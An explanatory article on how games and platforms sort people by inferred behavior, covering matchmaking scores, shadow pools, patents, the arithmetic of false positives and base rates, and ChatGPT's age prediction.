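# AI Systems That Sort People by Inferred Behavior: Evidence, Due Process and Ethics

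## What is behavioral sorting?

Behavioral sorting means grouping people or treating them differently based on what software infers about their behavior. Online games use it to match players, social platforms use it to decide how many people see a post, and some public agencies use it to decide which cases to examine more closely. People are often unaware that they are being sorted, and they sometimes suspect sorting that isn't happening.

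Suppose someone starts playing an online shooter and for a week meets only strangers who fire on sight. The software may have recorded that this player tends to shoot first and chosen similar opponents. The player may log on at an hour when more aggressive people are playing. Or it may be luck. If half of all strangers fire on sight, about one player in a thousand will meet ten hostile strangers in a row, which is about a thousand people in a game with a million players. The player can't tell from inside a match which explanation is right. Players of ARC Raiders, who may fight or spare one another, argued about this in late 2025, when FRVR, in *Arc Raiders dev confirms aggression-based matchmaking isn’t a hoax* (2025), described some players with wholly pleasant experiences and others with violent ones. The studio's chief executive confirmed that the game does match people by how readily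 they attack. But TechRadar, in *Yes, Arc Raiders does matchmake you based on how friendly or aggressive*, reported that the studio had only recently added the feature, so some of the early suspicion may have been unfounded.

In *The shadow banning controversy*, Savolainen (2022) calls such beliefs "algorithmic folklore", which users pass on informally and which can conflict with official accounts. These beliefs are common in games. Players of the team game Dota 2 talk of a "shadow pool" where badly behaved players are grouped together without being told, though Esports Edition found it unclear whether the pool exists. Players of League of Legends talk of a "losers queue" that gives bad teammates to anyone on a losing streak. According to Dot Esports' *Get good*, Matt Leung-Harrison, lead gameplay designer at the game's maker, Riot Games, has flatly denied this and insists that the game matches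 people only by skill rating.

### Four steps

In behavioral sorting, software records signals of what a person does, derives a label or score from those signals, and applies a rule to that label or score. The rule puts the person in a particular group or changes how the service treats them.

Dota 2 sorts players by behavior, and its maker, Valve, publicly describes the system in Steam Support's *Dota* page on low-priority matchmaking. The signals are abandoned matches, long idle periods, abuse of characters' abilities and reports from other players. The system involves little inference, because it uses a count of these events in place of a judgment of the person. To allow for occasional crashes, one abandoned match does not trigger the penalty, but a pattern of them does. A penalized account can play only one restricted game mode, earns no item drops, and must win a set number of matches,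 five at most, to end the penalty. Friends who join a penalized player's group are also placed in the low-priority pool for as long as the group lasts.

Behavioral sorting differs from a ban because it keeps people in the service under changed conditions, so it can go on for a long time without their noticing. It also differs from sorting by age, which is a fact about a person and involves no judgment of conduct. Skill rating is harder to distinguish because it follows the same four steps, from recorded results to a number to a choice of opponents. The only real difference is that the number estimates how well people play instead of how they treat others while playing.

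People sort themselves when they are grouped by stated preference. Schroth (2026) reported in *Arc Raiders Will Test a PvE-Only Toggle Next Month* that the studio behind ARC Raiders announced a trial of optional matches in September 2026 in which players cannot hurt one another. But what people say they want is an imperfect guide to what they enjoy. Kicevski (2026) found in *ARC Raiders' PvE Test Has Some Players Missing the Threat* that some players wanted the danger back once it was gone.

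### Four forms

Four forms of sorting recur across games, platforms and public agencies.

- Matching with similar others: the software fills a match or a group with people whose conduct resembles the person's own.
- Quarantine: the operator moves people into a separate pool, which game developers call a "prisoner's island" when it holds only players sanctioned for bad conduct, and which is a shadow pool when nobody tells them.
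- Visibility reduction: a platform shows someone's posts to fewer people without removing them.
- Restricted or more closely watched service: people keep the service but lose parts of it, or face more checks than others do.

Some systems combine these forms. Dota's low-priority system combines quarantine with restricted service, and PCGamesN reported that Valve also used a behavior score, a number summarizing a player's past conduct, in ordinary matchmaking, while keeping the lowest scorers in a separate queue. Whether sorting is secret is a separate question from which form it takes. Inforrm (2022), the blog of the International Forum for Responsible Media, published a definition of shadowbanning as reducing the visibility of content without alerting the user. A platform that told the user would still be restricting the post in the same way, but it would be treating the user rather differently.

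### The terms of error

All of these systems make mistakes, and an invented game can illustrate the terms used to describe them. The game has 10,000 players, of whom 500 actually abuse others in chat. The base rate, the share of a population that engages in the conduct in question, is therefore 5 percent. The company cannot listen to every conversation, so it counts how many reports each player receives per hundred matches. This count is a proxy metric, a measurable figure that stands in for the thing that matters. The company flags everyone with a count of six or more, so six is the threshold, the score at which treatment changes.

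Suppose this rule catches 400 of the 500 abusers and also flags 475 of the 9,500 players who did nothing wrong. Those 475 are false positives, and the 100 abusers it misses are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged players who are abusers, here 400 out of 875, or 46 percent.

| Case | Abusers among 10,000 | Correctly flagged | False positives | False negatives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
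| Threshold of 6 reports | 500 | 400 | 475 | 100 | 46% |
| Threshold of 12 reports | 500 | 250 | 50 | 250 | 83% |
| Threshold of 6, rarer abuse | 100 | 80 | 495 | 20 | 14% |

Doubling the threshold avoids flagging most innocent people but misses half the abusers. No threshold avoids both errors, so setting it means deciding who bears them. In the last row, the rule keeps the lower threshold and still catches 80 percent of abusers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Only the base rate changes. Precision falls sharply because there are now so many innocent people that the 5 percent wrongly flagged far outnumber the few real abusers.

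Overall accuracy does not show any of this. With the threshold at six and 500 abusers, the company classifies 94 percent of its players correctly, but a rule that flagged nobody would classify 95 percent correctly.

A bad proxy causes a different kind of harm. Esports Edition described how viewers reported popular Dota 2 streamers for fun during live broadcasts, which put some streamers in low-priority matchmaking. A higher threshold would do little to help them, since a famous streamer may well receive more malicious reports than most real offenders receive honest ones.

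### From hidden bans to patents

Moderators were hiding people from one another long before software did it at scale. In the text-based multiplayer games known as MUDs, administrators could "toad" an offender. In one version that Vice traced, this removed the marker that the system used to recognize a player, making the person invisible to everyone else. Citadel, a program for running dial-up bulletin boards, gained a "problem user bit" around 1986. Moderators of the humor forum Something Awful came up with the name "shadow ban" in 2001. The forum's founder, Rich Kyanka, told Vice that they used the practice as a joke on deliberate trolls and dropped it within a year in favor of simply banning people.

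Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, catalogued the techniques in *Suspension, Ban or Hellban?*, a 2011 post on his blog Coding Horror. A "hellbanned" user keeps posting without knowing that nobody else can see the posts. A "slowbanned" user finds that every page loads slowly, and an "errorbanned" user gets random errors. Atwood also described a variant he thought particularly cruel, in which hellbanned users can see only themselves and one another, which is effectively a shadow pool. People who ran large communities had told him that they secretly hellbanned and slowbanned their worst users. He thought the methods worked but found them disingenuous, and he held that everyone has a right to know "what sort of jail their community uses".

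In nearly all these cases, a moderator was targeting a particular nuisance. Games moved toward automated rules. In June 2012 Rockstar, the publisher of the shooter Max Payne 3, began sending players who used hacked files to a "Cheaters Pool" where they could play only against each other. Rose (2012), in *Max Payne 3 cheaters forced to play against each other*, described the pool as a trial of an alternative to bans. Five weeks later Riot filed for a patent on a broader system that scored every player.

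*Systems and methods that enable player matching for multi-player online games* (Lin and Sottosanti, 2017), a patent, claims a "harassment score" based on how often, how recently and for what other players have reported someone. It combines the score with matchmaking, peer review of the reports, and punishments decided by a human administrator. A continuation under the same title (Lin and Sottosanti, 2022) describes the system in more detail. After each match, players can commend or report one another, and the system uses fixed thresholds to sort them into personality categories. A "Leader" has more than 500 commendations, with at least a quarter each for friendliness, helpfulness and teamwork. A "Verbal Aggressor" may have more than 50 negative reports, with at least a quarter for verbal abuse and a quarter for offensive language. The inventors suggest building a team from one Leader and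 four good "Teammates", but propose no team for Verbal Aggressors.

The inventors foresaw abuse of the buttons, so they ration commendations to 30 plus three per match played and discount praise from teammates whom a player picked personally. In the patent, they also describe two ways of running the same engine. Players could choose it from a menu as "Social Pick", or it could work inside the existing modes "by default without the user's knowledge". These two options capture most of the difference between sorting by stated preference and sorting by inference. When the filings drew attention in 2020, Richman (2020), in *Riot is building a "good behavior island" to deal with toxicity*, reported that players had a different worry, which was that teammates would commend a foul-mouthed player for being good at the game.

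Amazon filed its own patent in December 2017 and received it in October 2020. Davis, Polesskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior-aware player selection for multiplayer electronic games*, start from the idea of putting all "toxic" players in one pool, and they find it too crude. A parent with small children may hate swearing and not care if a teammate leaves early, while another player may feel the reverse. So each player gets two lists of numbers between −1 and 1. One records how strongly the player likes or dislikes each behavior, and the other how much the player tends to do it. The affinity of player *a* for player *b* is

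A(a, b) = p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … + pₙbₙ

where each *p* is *a*'s preference about a behavior and each *b* is *b*'s tendency toward it. The software can add the affinities in both directions, and it groups players whose affinities pass a threshold.

A parent who rates swearing at −1 and leaving early at 0 has an affinity of −0.8 for someone who scores 0.8 on swearing, no matter how often that person leaves early. The same parent has an affinity of +0.9 for someone who often leaves early but scores −0.9 on swearing, because the product of two negatives is positive.

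The press mostly missed this. Business Insider's Ben Gilbert presented the single toxic pool as Amazon's new idea, and described the refinement as matching players who swear a lot with each other. The formula does that only if those players like being sworn at. Two people who swear at 0.8 and rate swearing at −1 have an affinity of −0.8 each way, so the software would keep them apart. Gilbert's description would be right, however, if a company guessed players' preferences by assuming that people like whatever they do. Davis and colleagues allow for software that infers preferences from play, and a designer who made that assumption would recreate the toxic pool.

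A company may not use the system it patents. Riot publicly opposed prisoner's islands in the same period. Riot Games (2017) wrote that such a system "gives up on these players by default", and that a small separate queue would mean more negativity, long waits and lopsided matches. Rock Paper Shotgun reported the view of Jeffrey Lin, the first-named inventor on Riot's patents, that grouping all the negative players together does not improve them. League of Legends did, however, keep a low-priority queue as a last resort.

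### "Segregation"

In 2012, VideoGamer's *Max Payne 3 cheaters pool goes live* reported with evident approval that Rockstar had kept its promise to "segregate" cheaters from law-abiding players. By the time of Amazon's patent, the word had become an accusation. Byteside's *Toxicity Ghettoing* warned of "software driven player segregation" and a gaming class system. Apart from the word's history, the complaint is that software would group people by a label they did not choose, regardless of how they got it. For example, someone who keeps dropping out of matches may be a sore loser or may have a poor internet connection.

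Developers tend to object more to how their systems are described than to the term itself. FRVR reported that Virgil Watkins, design lead on ARC Raiders, told PC Gamer that "there's no such thing as a friendly lobby or an aggressive lobby", because the system still mixes everybody. The objection has some merit, since a score that only influences the choice of opponents does not close players off as Rockstar's pool did. But if the software gives conduct enough weight, a player at one end of the scale will almost never meet anyone from the other, even without a closed pool. Calling a system "not binary" does not establish how much weight it gives conduct.

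## How does a system turn behavior into a score and a group?

The makers of ARC Raiders, Call of Duty, Dota 2 and Counter-Strike have all outlined how they turn behavior into scores and groups. None has published the formula for its behavior score, so anyone who wants to see how such a score changes has to use an illustrative formula.

### Signals

Reports from other players are the easiest signal to collect, but players often get them wrong. Activision runs an anti-cheat system called RICOCHET for its Call of Duty games. In its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* for the season that began in spring 2025, the company said that over 60 percent of the cheating reports in its game Warzone were against console players, although its data showed very few cheaters on consoles. It concluded that most of these reporters had lost to someone with a legitimate advantage, such as an in-game ability that reveals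 where opponents are. That conclusion assumes Activision detects cheating on consoles about as well as on PCs, and if it does not, some of those reports were right.

Activision also counts a report only once, even if the same person files it 10,000 times, and it then trusts that account's later reports less. This protects a player from one angry opponent who uses a script to file reports. It would do less for the Dota 2 streamers whose viewers reported them for fun, because each report came from a different person.

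Chat is easier to check because the software has the words. Since August 2023, software has analyzed a Dota 2 player's chat during the match when someone reports it as toxic. According to Hawk Live, if the software finds the chat toxic, the offender loses text and voice chat for the rest of the match and can send pings and preset phrases only every thirty seconds. The report determines which chat is checked, and a classifier, a program that assigns text to categories, determines whether it is toxic. Voice chat can go through the same kind of classifier once software has transcribed it, but this adds transcription mistakes to classification mistakes.

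Choosing which game events to count is difficult, even though they look like the most objective signal because the game's own servers record who shot whom. Activision's white paper *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) works through the problem for a mode in which the team with the most kills wins. Counting kills alone rates a player with 10 kills and 1 death the same as a player with 10 kills and 20 deaths. Dividing kills by deaths fixes that, but players can then kill their own characters to lower their rating and get easier opponents. Counting only deaths caused by enemies prevents this, but it gives someone who joined in the last minute the same rating as someone who earned the same numbers over a full match. Conduct is even harder to score than skill, because the same shot can be an ambush or a response to one.

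Some game companies run a model on recorded matches. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (May 2025) described a tool that replays matches and uses machine learning to estimate the probability that a player can see through walls, which the company calls a "sus score". According to Activision, the score only moved a case up the queue for a human reviewer, who decided whether to ban the player. An error in a score used this way wastes some of a reviewer's time, but it would harm the player if the score changed their treatment automatically.

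### Averaging over time

One match says little about anyone, so the software has to combine many. A simple way is a moving average:

s_t = (1 − α)s_(t−1) + αx_t

Here x_t is the label for the latest round, say 1 if the player attacked someone first and 0 if not. The score before the round is s_(t−1), the score after it is s_t, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the latest round counts. With α at 0.1, the new score is nine-tenths old score and one-tenth latest label. Each further round multiplies the weight of an old label by 0.9, so a label keeps about 48 percent of its original weight after seven rounds and 12 percent after twenty.

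| α | Rounds until a label loses half its weight | Score of a wholly peaceful player after one attack | After seven attacks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | about 7 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 0.02 | about 34 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

With a high α, a person's score recovers quickly when they reform, but one bad evening can also dominate it. Lowering α reduces the effect of that evening, but a real change then takes weeks to show. Activision found the same trade-off in its skill ratings and called stability and rapid correction "largely at odds". This formula also updates by round rather than by date, so someone who stops playing for a year returns with the same score.

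The designer can soften the trade-off by letting α vary. Valve's *Matchmaking!* (2013) describes a similar approach to skill ratings in Dota 2, where the system stores an uncertainty alongside each player's rating. When the uncertainty is high, as with a new account, each match changes the rating a lot. As results keep matching expectations, the uncertainty and the adjustments shrink, though a surprising result tends to raise the uncertainty again. A behavior score could work the same way, changing quickly for a new player and slowly for someone with a thousand matches on record.

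Some rounds also reveal more about a player than others. Until May 2026, ARC Raiders gave too much weight to rounds in which almost nothing happened, such as when a player arrived and immediately surrendered. Suppose the software labels such a round 0, for peaceful. At an α of 0.1, ten quick surrenders would cut a habitual attacker's score to about a third of its former value, even if the player did nothing friendly. If those rounds had an α of 0.02 instead, the score would keep 82 percent of its value. Embark Studios, which makes ARC Raiders, announced a fix of this kind in *Notes on The Matchmaking System* (2026), and low-activity rounds now count for less.

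### Learning from earlier bans

Unlike a moving average, which summarizes what someone did, a trained model estimates what they will do, and it can draw on facts unrelated to any one match. Counter-Strike moved in this direction in 2017. Its earlier system, Prime, admitted players who had linked a phone and reached a certain rank. PC Gamer's *Valve's new CS:GO matchmaking system considers your overall behavior on Steam* reported Valve's complaint that this created a "hard boundary" in the community. The replacement, Trust Factor, uses a wider range of information, which Valve's announcement said includes hours spent in the game, how often others had reported the player for cheating, and time spent in other games on Steam, Valve's online store and game platform. Valve said that most players generated fewer reports in its trial.

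Valve has since said less. Steam Support's *CS2* page on Trust Factor does not list the factors or give players a way to look up their own score. Valve explains that it does not want people to worry about any particular action while they play, and that updates would soon make a list out of date. The page confirms that a phone number and a rank in the game count. It also says that newcomers to Counter-Strike with a good record elsewhere on Steam will probably start with a high score.

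Valve's 2018 patent, *Machine-Learned Trust Scoring for Player Matchmaking*, describes in more detail how such a score could work, though Counter-Strike may use a different design. Engineers take a sample of past accounts and label each one by whether Valve banned it for cheating. They then train a model to tell the banned accounts from the others, using a long list of features for each account. The model gives every account a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that cheating is less likely. The score need not equal the probability of honest play, so a score of 0.3 does not necessarily mean a 30 percent chance of honest play.

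Many of the features are things a player would hardly think of as behavior. The patent lists headshot percentage and past cheating reports, but also the time of day someone plays, how much they spend per transaction, where they log in from, and how often they have changed their phone number, address or means of payment. A toy version shows what such facts can do. Suppose the model estimates the chance of cheating as

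p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −4 + 0.4 × (reports per 100 matches) − 0.5 × (account age in years)

Someone with six reports and a new account gets a z of −1.6 and an estimated chance of 17 percent. Someone with six reports and a four-year-old account gets a z of −3.6 and an estimated chance of less than 3 percent. The scores differ because Valve banned people with old accounts less often in the training sample. The model learns only from bans, so the lower ban rate could mean that these people cheated less often or that Valve caught them less often.

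Valve's engineers expected the scores to fall into two clusters, a low one of probable cheaters and a higher one of everyone else. If so, the matchmaker can treat everyone in the higher cluster more or less alike and concentrate on isolating the lower one. The engineers also expected the model to fail on unusual players. Professional players and Valve staff investigating something do not behave like average players, so the patent lets the company manually give both groups a high score that the model cannot change, but ordinary players who behave unusually get no such protection.

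### Weighing conduct against everything else

Once people have scores, the software must decide whom to put together. Most matchmaking comes down to a measure of distance between any two people who are waiting, with a smaller distance meaning a better match. A version that includes conduct is

D(i, j) = w₁ × |skillᵢ − skillⱼ| + w₂ × |behaviorᵢ − behaviorⱼ| + w₃ × latencyᵢⱼ

where latency is the connection delay the two would suffer on a shared server, and each w is a weight that the designer chooses. Call of Duty's published distance has the same form but different ingredients. It adds up geographic distance, the weighted difference in skill, and a fixed penalty when two people use different kinds of controls. Conduct does not appear in it.

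The weights can change who gets matched. For example, a mostly peaceful player might have a skill of 0.50 and an aggression score of 0.10, with two candidates whose connections are equally good. One has nearly the same skill, 0.52, but an aggression score of 0.80. The other is much more skilled, at 0.80, and almost as peaceful as the player, at 0.15. If skill has a weight of 1 and behavior a weight of 0.2, the distance is 0.16 to the aggressive candidate and 0.31 to the peaceful one, so the software picks the aggressive one. If behavior also has a weight of 1, the distances are 0.72 and 0.35, and it picks the peaceful candidate, who will probably win every fight. The choice flips when the weight on behavior passes about 0.43.

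This happened in Dota 2 in 2017. For some months Valve gave its behavior score so much weight that, as Dot Esports reported, matches mixed players of very different skill. PCGamesN traced part of the trouble to an attempt to help beginners by placing them with consistently polite players, who then had match after match with people who did not know the game. On October 3, Valve's *Product Update* (2017) announced that behavior would now mainly affect "a very small percentage" of the worst offenders, and that the software would match beginners by how many games they had played. This is close to the design in the Counter-Strike patent, which isolates the bottom hump and leaves everyone else alone.

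In practice no software finds the smallest possible total distance. Activision points out that 300 waiting players can form almost 900 billion billion lobbies of twelve. So every five seconds its software sorts the candidates around each search by distance, keeps the closest, and tries to build a lobby from them. It then applies limits, which rule out some candidates instead of ranking them as weights do. The limits loosen the longer a search runs, and the limit on skill loosens faster than the limit on connection quality, so someone who waits long enough will get a match with a good connection against people of rather different ability.

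The longer players wait, the wider the range of skill they will accept, but their wait does not widen anyone else's range. Matching therefore loosens more slowly, because everyone in the lobby has to accept a newcomer. In one of Activision's worked examples, a player in the 65th percentile of skill will accept anyone from the 55th to the 75th. Another player, in the 50th percentile, would accept the first but falls outside that range, so the software keeps them apart.

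In 2013, Valve described another way to decide when to stop searching. The Dota 2 matchmaker scored each possible match on several criteria, including team balance, similar experience and a shared language, and formed the match as soon as the weighted average passed a threshold. A Valve developer has since confirmed, in WIN.gg's *Valve dev debunks Dota 2 players’ “forced 50% win rate” theory*, that behavior score is one of the factors, along with language, latency and number of games played. He was responding to a suspicion that the software forces each player's wins and losses to even out. He explained that win rates tend toward half because the software is designed to make each match even, and that it has no target win rate for any individual.

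### How a pool runs thin

Each added matching requirement keeps only a fraction of the players who met the previous ones. Suppose 10,000 people are waiting to play. If 25 percent are close enough for a good connection, 2,500 remain, and if 20 percent of those are near enough in skill, 500 remain. Requiring a behavior group that contains 2 percent of players then leaves 10, which is enough for one match of Dota 2 but two short of a standard Call of Duty match. At a quiet hour with 1,000 people waiting, the same requirements would leave one person.

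The arithmetic assumes that the 2 percent are spread evenly across regions and skill levels. The operator can bring the group back up to 50 by dropping the skill limit, and to 200 by dropping the regional limit as well, but by then the matches are lopsided and the connections poor. People in a small behavior group therefore tend to get worse matches in every other respect, even if nobody intended it.

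Discussing ARC Raiders in a webinar summarized by Thriving in Games Group (2026), the game designer Kimberly Voll said developers want matches to be fair, fast and free of delay but can typically get only two of the three. With enough filters, even a large game can have waits of five to ten minutes. Embark has seen a brief version of this tradeoff after each update to ARC Raiders. For a few minutes, while most players are still downloading the update, those already online get rougher matches.

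Call of Duty is a longer-lasting case, though it sorts computers rather than conduct. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2026) explained that PCs that fail a remote check of their security settings now play in a separate pool from consoles and PCs that pass. Because that pool is small, Activision limits it to one playlist in each of its two current games. The company concedes that some PCs fail because of faulty hardware or firmware, not tampering.

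Operators can also anticipate a shortage of players. Older matchmaking systems widened their limits only after someone had waited a long time. Microsoft's *TrueMatch Matchmaking System* sets them by how many players are nearby, so a search in a thinly populated region starts with wide limits. Microsoft says this halves the wait there. The same approach would work for behavior groups, but a player in a quiet region would then meet more people unlike themselves than a player with the same score in a busy region.

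### A sliding scale and a separate pool

ARC Raiders and Call of Duty both separate players by behavior, and their makers have described the systems in enough detail to compare them.

ARC Raiders places every player on a continuous scale, from people who almost always cooperate to people who fight whenever they can, and Embark says most fall in between. A player's position depends on how they have treated other players over many rounds. One shot or kill does not move them far, and if their habits change, the people they are matched with change gradually. Embark says that equipment, answers to the survey after a round, and looting a player whom someone else knocked down have no effect. Updates do not erase the record. Since May 2026, the software has also distinguished starting a fight from defending oneself.

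The scale only makes players more likely to meet others near them on it. Embark guarantees no type of lobby and says no server exists where other players will never attack. It wants some danger to remain, and it writes that the system "isn't a full-blown attempt to segregate playstyles". Embark has not published how strongly distance on the scale affects matching, but an example shows how much it could matter. Suppose the chance of drawing a given stranger is proportional to e^(−d/h), where d is the distance between the two players on the scale and h is a tolerance that the designer sets. If equal numbers of people are waiting at 0.1 and at 0.9, a peaceful player at 0.1 will draw about 12 of every 100 strangers from the aggressive end when h is 0.4, and about 1 in 3,000 when h is 0.1.

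Call of Duty's Limited Matchmaking, which players call shadowban lobbies, immediately moves an account into a separate pool when the game's software detects suspicious activity. The player can keep playing there while Activision's staff collect and examine evidence. The software might flag an account for a sudden large change in how it plays, or a brand-new account for improbable statistics. Activision says explicitly that a flag is not a finding of wrongdoing and that players in the pool may have done nothing wrong. If the review clears the account, it returns to ordinary matchmaking, though a later flag can send it back.

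ARC Raiders applies a mild treatment to everybody with no end date, while Limited Matchmaking applies a severe one to very few people until somebody reaches a decision. In spring 2025, Activision said that less than 0.15 percent of players were under Limited Matchmaking. Of 10,000 people waiting, that would be at most 15, or about four if a region filter kept 25 percent of them. The real pool is larger because players bring their friends into it, which has little to do with cheating.

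Activision can also leave suspects in the match and interfere with their play. Its software can make a detected cheater's weapons disappear or their vehicle explode while it gathers data for a permanent ban. Activision's September *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) reports that such measures disrupted more than 55,000 cheaters in August. Many then identified themselves by complaining on social media.

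### Whose score counts in a group of friends?

When friends want to play a match together, the software needs one score for the whole party. The obvious choice is to average their scores, and Call of Duty does roughly this with skill to avoid lopsided matches when an elite player teams up with an average one. Matching on the average player's skill would let the elite player dominate, and matching on the elite player's skill would leave the friend at the bottom of every lobby.

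Averaging a party's trust scores works badly because a cheater could raise their standing by playing with honest friends. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 would average 0.55, which might be enough to lift the less trusted player out of the bottom group. Counter-Strike therefore uses the party's lowest score, here 0.2, so the honest friend is matched as if their score were 0.2 too. Valve warns some players before they start that a friend's score will affect the match, and the warning comes in a milder and a stronger form. In Limited Matchmaking, one flagged member likewise takes the whole party into the separate pool, and unflagged members get out by leaving the party. Activision says it designed the rule to stop people from evading a review, and by September 2025 it reported that over 75 percent of the pool had come in through parties.

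ARC Raiders counts every member of a squad and gives the leader no extra weight. TechRadar reported that Embark's chief executive, Patrick Söderlund, told an interviewer he didn't know what happens to a squad that mixes fighters and pacifists. How to treat mixed squads is a less pressing question here than in Counter-Strike, because nobody gains much by posing as a pacifist's friend, except perhaps a player looking for easy victims.

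### Changing the service instead of the company

A score can also decide what people may do, whoever they play with, as it increasingly does in Dota 2. In 2019, Valve took text and voice chat away from anyone with a behavior score below 3,000 until the score recovered, according to GamingOnLinux's *Dota 2 matchmaking may be less terrible now for solo players* (2019). Valve hoped this would protect other players and warn those whose behavior was getting worse. In August 2023, it split the score into separate behavior and communication scores and raised the maximum of each from 10,000 to 12,000. ONE Esports' *Dota 2 Summer update* reported that players now need a behavior score of 3,000 to enter ranked matches and 5,000 to pause a game. GamingOnLinux's *New update for Dota 2 might pull me back in* (2023) added that a low score can also stop players from receiving items after matches.

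Players can see these scores, unlike their Trust Factor. One player asked Steam's support staff about the scores and posted the reply in a forum thread titled *Valve got back to me about "behavior score"*. The staff wrote that the scores update after each standard match, that reports, abandoned matches and deliberate sabotage lower them, and that playing without any of these raises them. They added that the system is automated and that they cannot adjust scores by hand, so a player whose score is wrongly low has to raise it by playing more matches.

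Chatbot companies have begun to sort their users too. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 20, 2026) announced that software would estimate whether each ChatGPT account on a consumer plan probably belongs to someone under 18. The software infers age largely from behavior. It uses how long the account has existed, what times of day its owner is active, how usage changes over time, and the age the owner gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics people talk about. The estimate can override the stated age, and it can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary service for a year may be moved to the version for teenagers.

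That version carries no advertising and limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges, and content that promotes extreme dieting. The account stays open, and OpenAI sends an email and a prompt inviting the user to verify their age. Adults can give a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company, after which OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting their age. A user moved by mistake can therefore correct the error by providing better evidence than the software had. This is faster than playing a run of matches with good behavior but requires more private information.

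When the software is unsure, OpenAI applies the teenage version, which amounts to setting a low threshold for treating a user as a minor. Let p be the estimated probability that the user is under 18, C the harm of treating a minor as an adult, and c the harm of treating an adult as a minor. The teenage version does less expected harm when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p is greater than c / (c + C). If treating a minor as an adult is nine times as harmful as treating an adult as a minor, the threshold is 10 percent, and the software should restrict a user who is 85 percent likely to be an adult. OpenAI has not published its threshold, but its stated preference for caution implies that it accepts restricting a fair number of adults to catch more minors.

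Restricting people's access is worthwhile only if the restricted version protects them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised, among other protections, to alert parents when a child might be in serious danger. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reported tests by a research institute at Common Sense Media, an American organization that reviews media for families. Testers posed as teenagers, one of them as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent, and talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder, in some cases for an hour. No parent received an alert, though some of the other safeguards worked.

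## How often are the wrong people sorted?

Companies rarely publish how often their software sorts the wrong people, and the accuracy figures they do publish can hide many mistakes. Suppose a game has a million players, and its detector catches 80 percent of offenders and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of innocent players, or one in 2,000. If 1 percent of players offend, it flags 8,000 offenders and 495 innocent players, so its precision, the share of flagged players who are offenders, is 94 percent. If only 0.1 percent offend, it flags 800 offenders and about 500 innocent players, and precision falls to 62 percent.

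| Share of players who offend | Offenders flagged | Innocent players flagged | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 495 | 94% | 99.75% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 500 | 62% | 99.93% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 500 | 14% | 99.95% |

As offenders become rarer, the detector's overall accuracy rises while its precision falls sharply. Accuracy rises because the detector classifies nearly all innocent players correctly and there are fewer offenders for it to miss.

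Here the system catches 80% of offenders and wrongly flags 0.05% of innocent players, so an offender is 1,600 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent player (0.80 / 0.0005). Multiplying 1,600 by the ratio of offenders to innocent players gives the ratio of right flags to wrong ones. Most flags are therefore wrong when there are more than 1,600 innocent players for every offender.

Riot's figures for League of Legends suggest that serious offenders are about that rare. In a May 2025 post that appears in Twogpedia's *Riot Games Reveals Details of Punishment System* (2025), lead gameplay designer Matt Leung-Harrison put the share of players who engage in repeated, egregious behavior at about 0.1 percent. Sacco (2014), in *Riot*, described an earlier company review of roughly 11,150 players in western Europe. Riot had restricted chat for 0.84 percent of them and escalated 0.04 percent, four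 or five people, for extreme toxicity. These figures count only players Riot caught, so the real shares were probably higher.

Cheating may be rarer still. In its */dev* retrospective on Vanguard, its anti-cheat software, Riot Games reported a scripter, someone whose software plays part of the game for them, in one of every 200 ranked matches. If each of those matches had one scripter among its ten players, scripters filled one player slot in 2,000. If the same share of the million players cheated, 56 percent of the detector's flags would be wrong.

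The base rate is higher if the software looks for bad incidents instead of bad people. Leung-Harrison wrote that 95 percent of disruptive incidents come from otherwise neutral or positive players who are having a bad day, so far more than 0.1 percent of players offend at some point. But a behavior score treats an incident as evidence about the person. Software can correctly detect that someone abused a teammate on Tuesday and still wrongly group them with habitual abusers for the next month. A company that checks only whether the incident happened will count that grouping as correct.

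### Riot's 99.95 percent

In spring 2025 Riot began using an improved detector for griefing, or deliberately ruining a match, for example by dying on purpose or trapping teammates behind a wall. Smith (2026), in *Riot is quietly rewriting how League handles trolls*, an article on the gaming site FinalBoss, reported that Riot claims the detector is 99.95 percent accurate. Smith did not define the figure and suggested asking "accurate compared to what?"

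Riot Games' main posts about the detector do not give its error rate. In the */dev* post announcing the detector, Riot wrote that it had tested the system on live matches to keep false positives low, and that it expected about ten times as many players a day to receive "legitimate bans" for ruining games. It confirmed the tenfold increase in a 2025 */dev* update. When it extended gameplay bans to severe chat abuse in 2026, it wrote in another */dev* post that it was confident in its detection models. Bans could rise tenfold at almost any level of precision, so the increase does not show what share of them were mistaken.

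The 99.95 percent could mean several things. If it is the share of all players whom the detector classifies correctly, a detector that never banned anyone would do at least as well whenever no more than 0.05 percent of players grief. If it is the share of innocent players whom the detector leaves alone, the opening example applies, and 38 percent of flags would be wrong if 0.1 percent of players grief. If it is the share of bans that are correct, only one ban in 2,000 is a mistake, which would be excellent. It might also mean that Riot reverses only 0.05 percent of bans on appeal, in which case innocent players who did not appeal are counted as guilty.

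In *Quick LoL Thoughts*, a post from May 2020, Riot Games admitted that it might have worried too much about wrong bans and too little about trolls. It asked players whether banning one honest player for two weeks was worth it if 19 trolls were banned too, and whether one undeserved ban in 100, or one in 1,000, would be acceptable. In the million-player game with 1,000 offenders, the loosest of these standards allows 42 wrong bans for 800 right ones, so the detector could flag no more than about one innocent player in 24,000. If Riot's figure is the share of innocent players left alone, the detector makes about twelve times as many mistakes as the loosest standard allows. If it is the share of bans that are correct, the detector makes half as many mistakes as the strictest standard allows.

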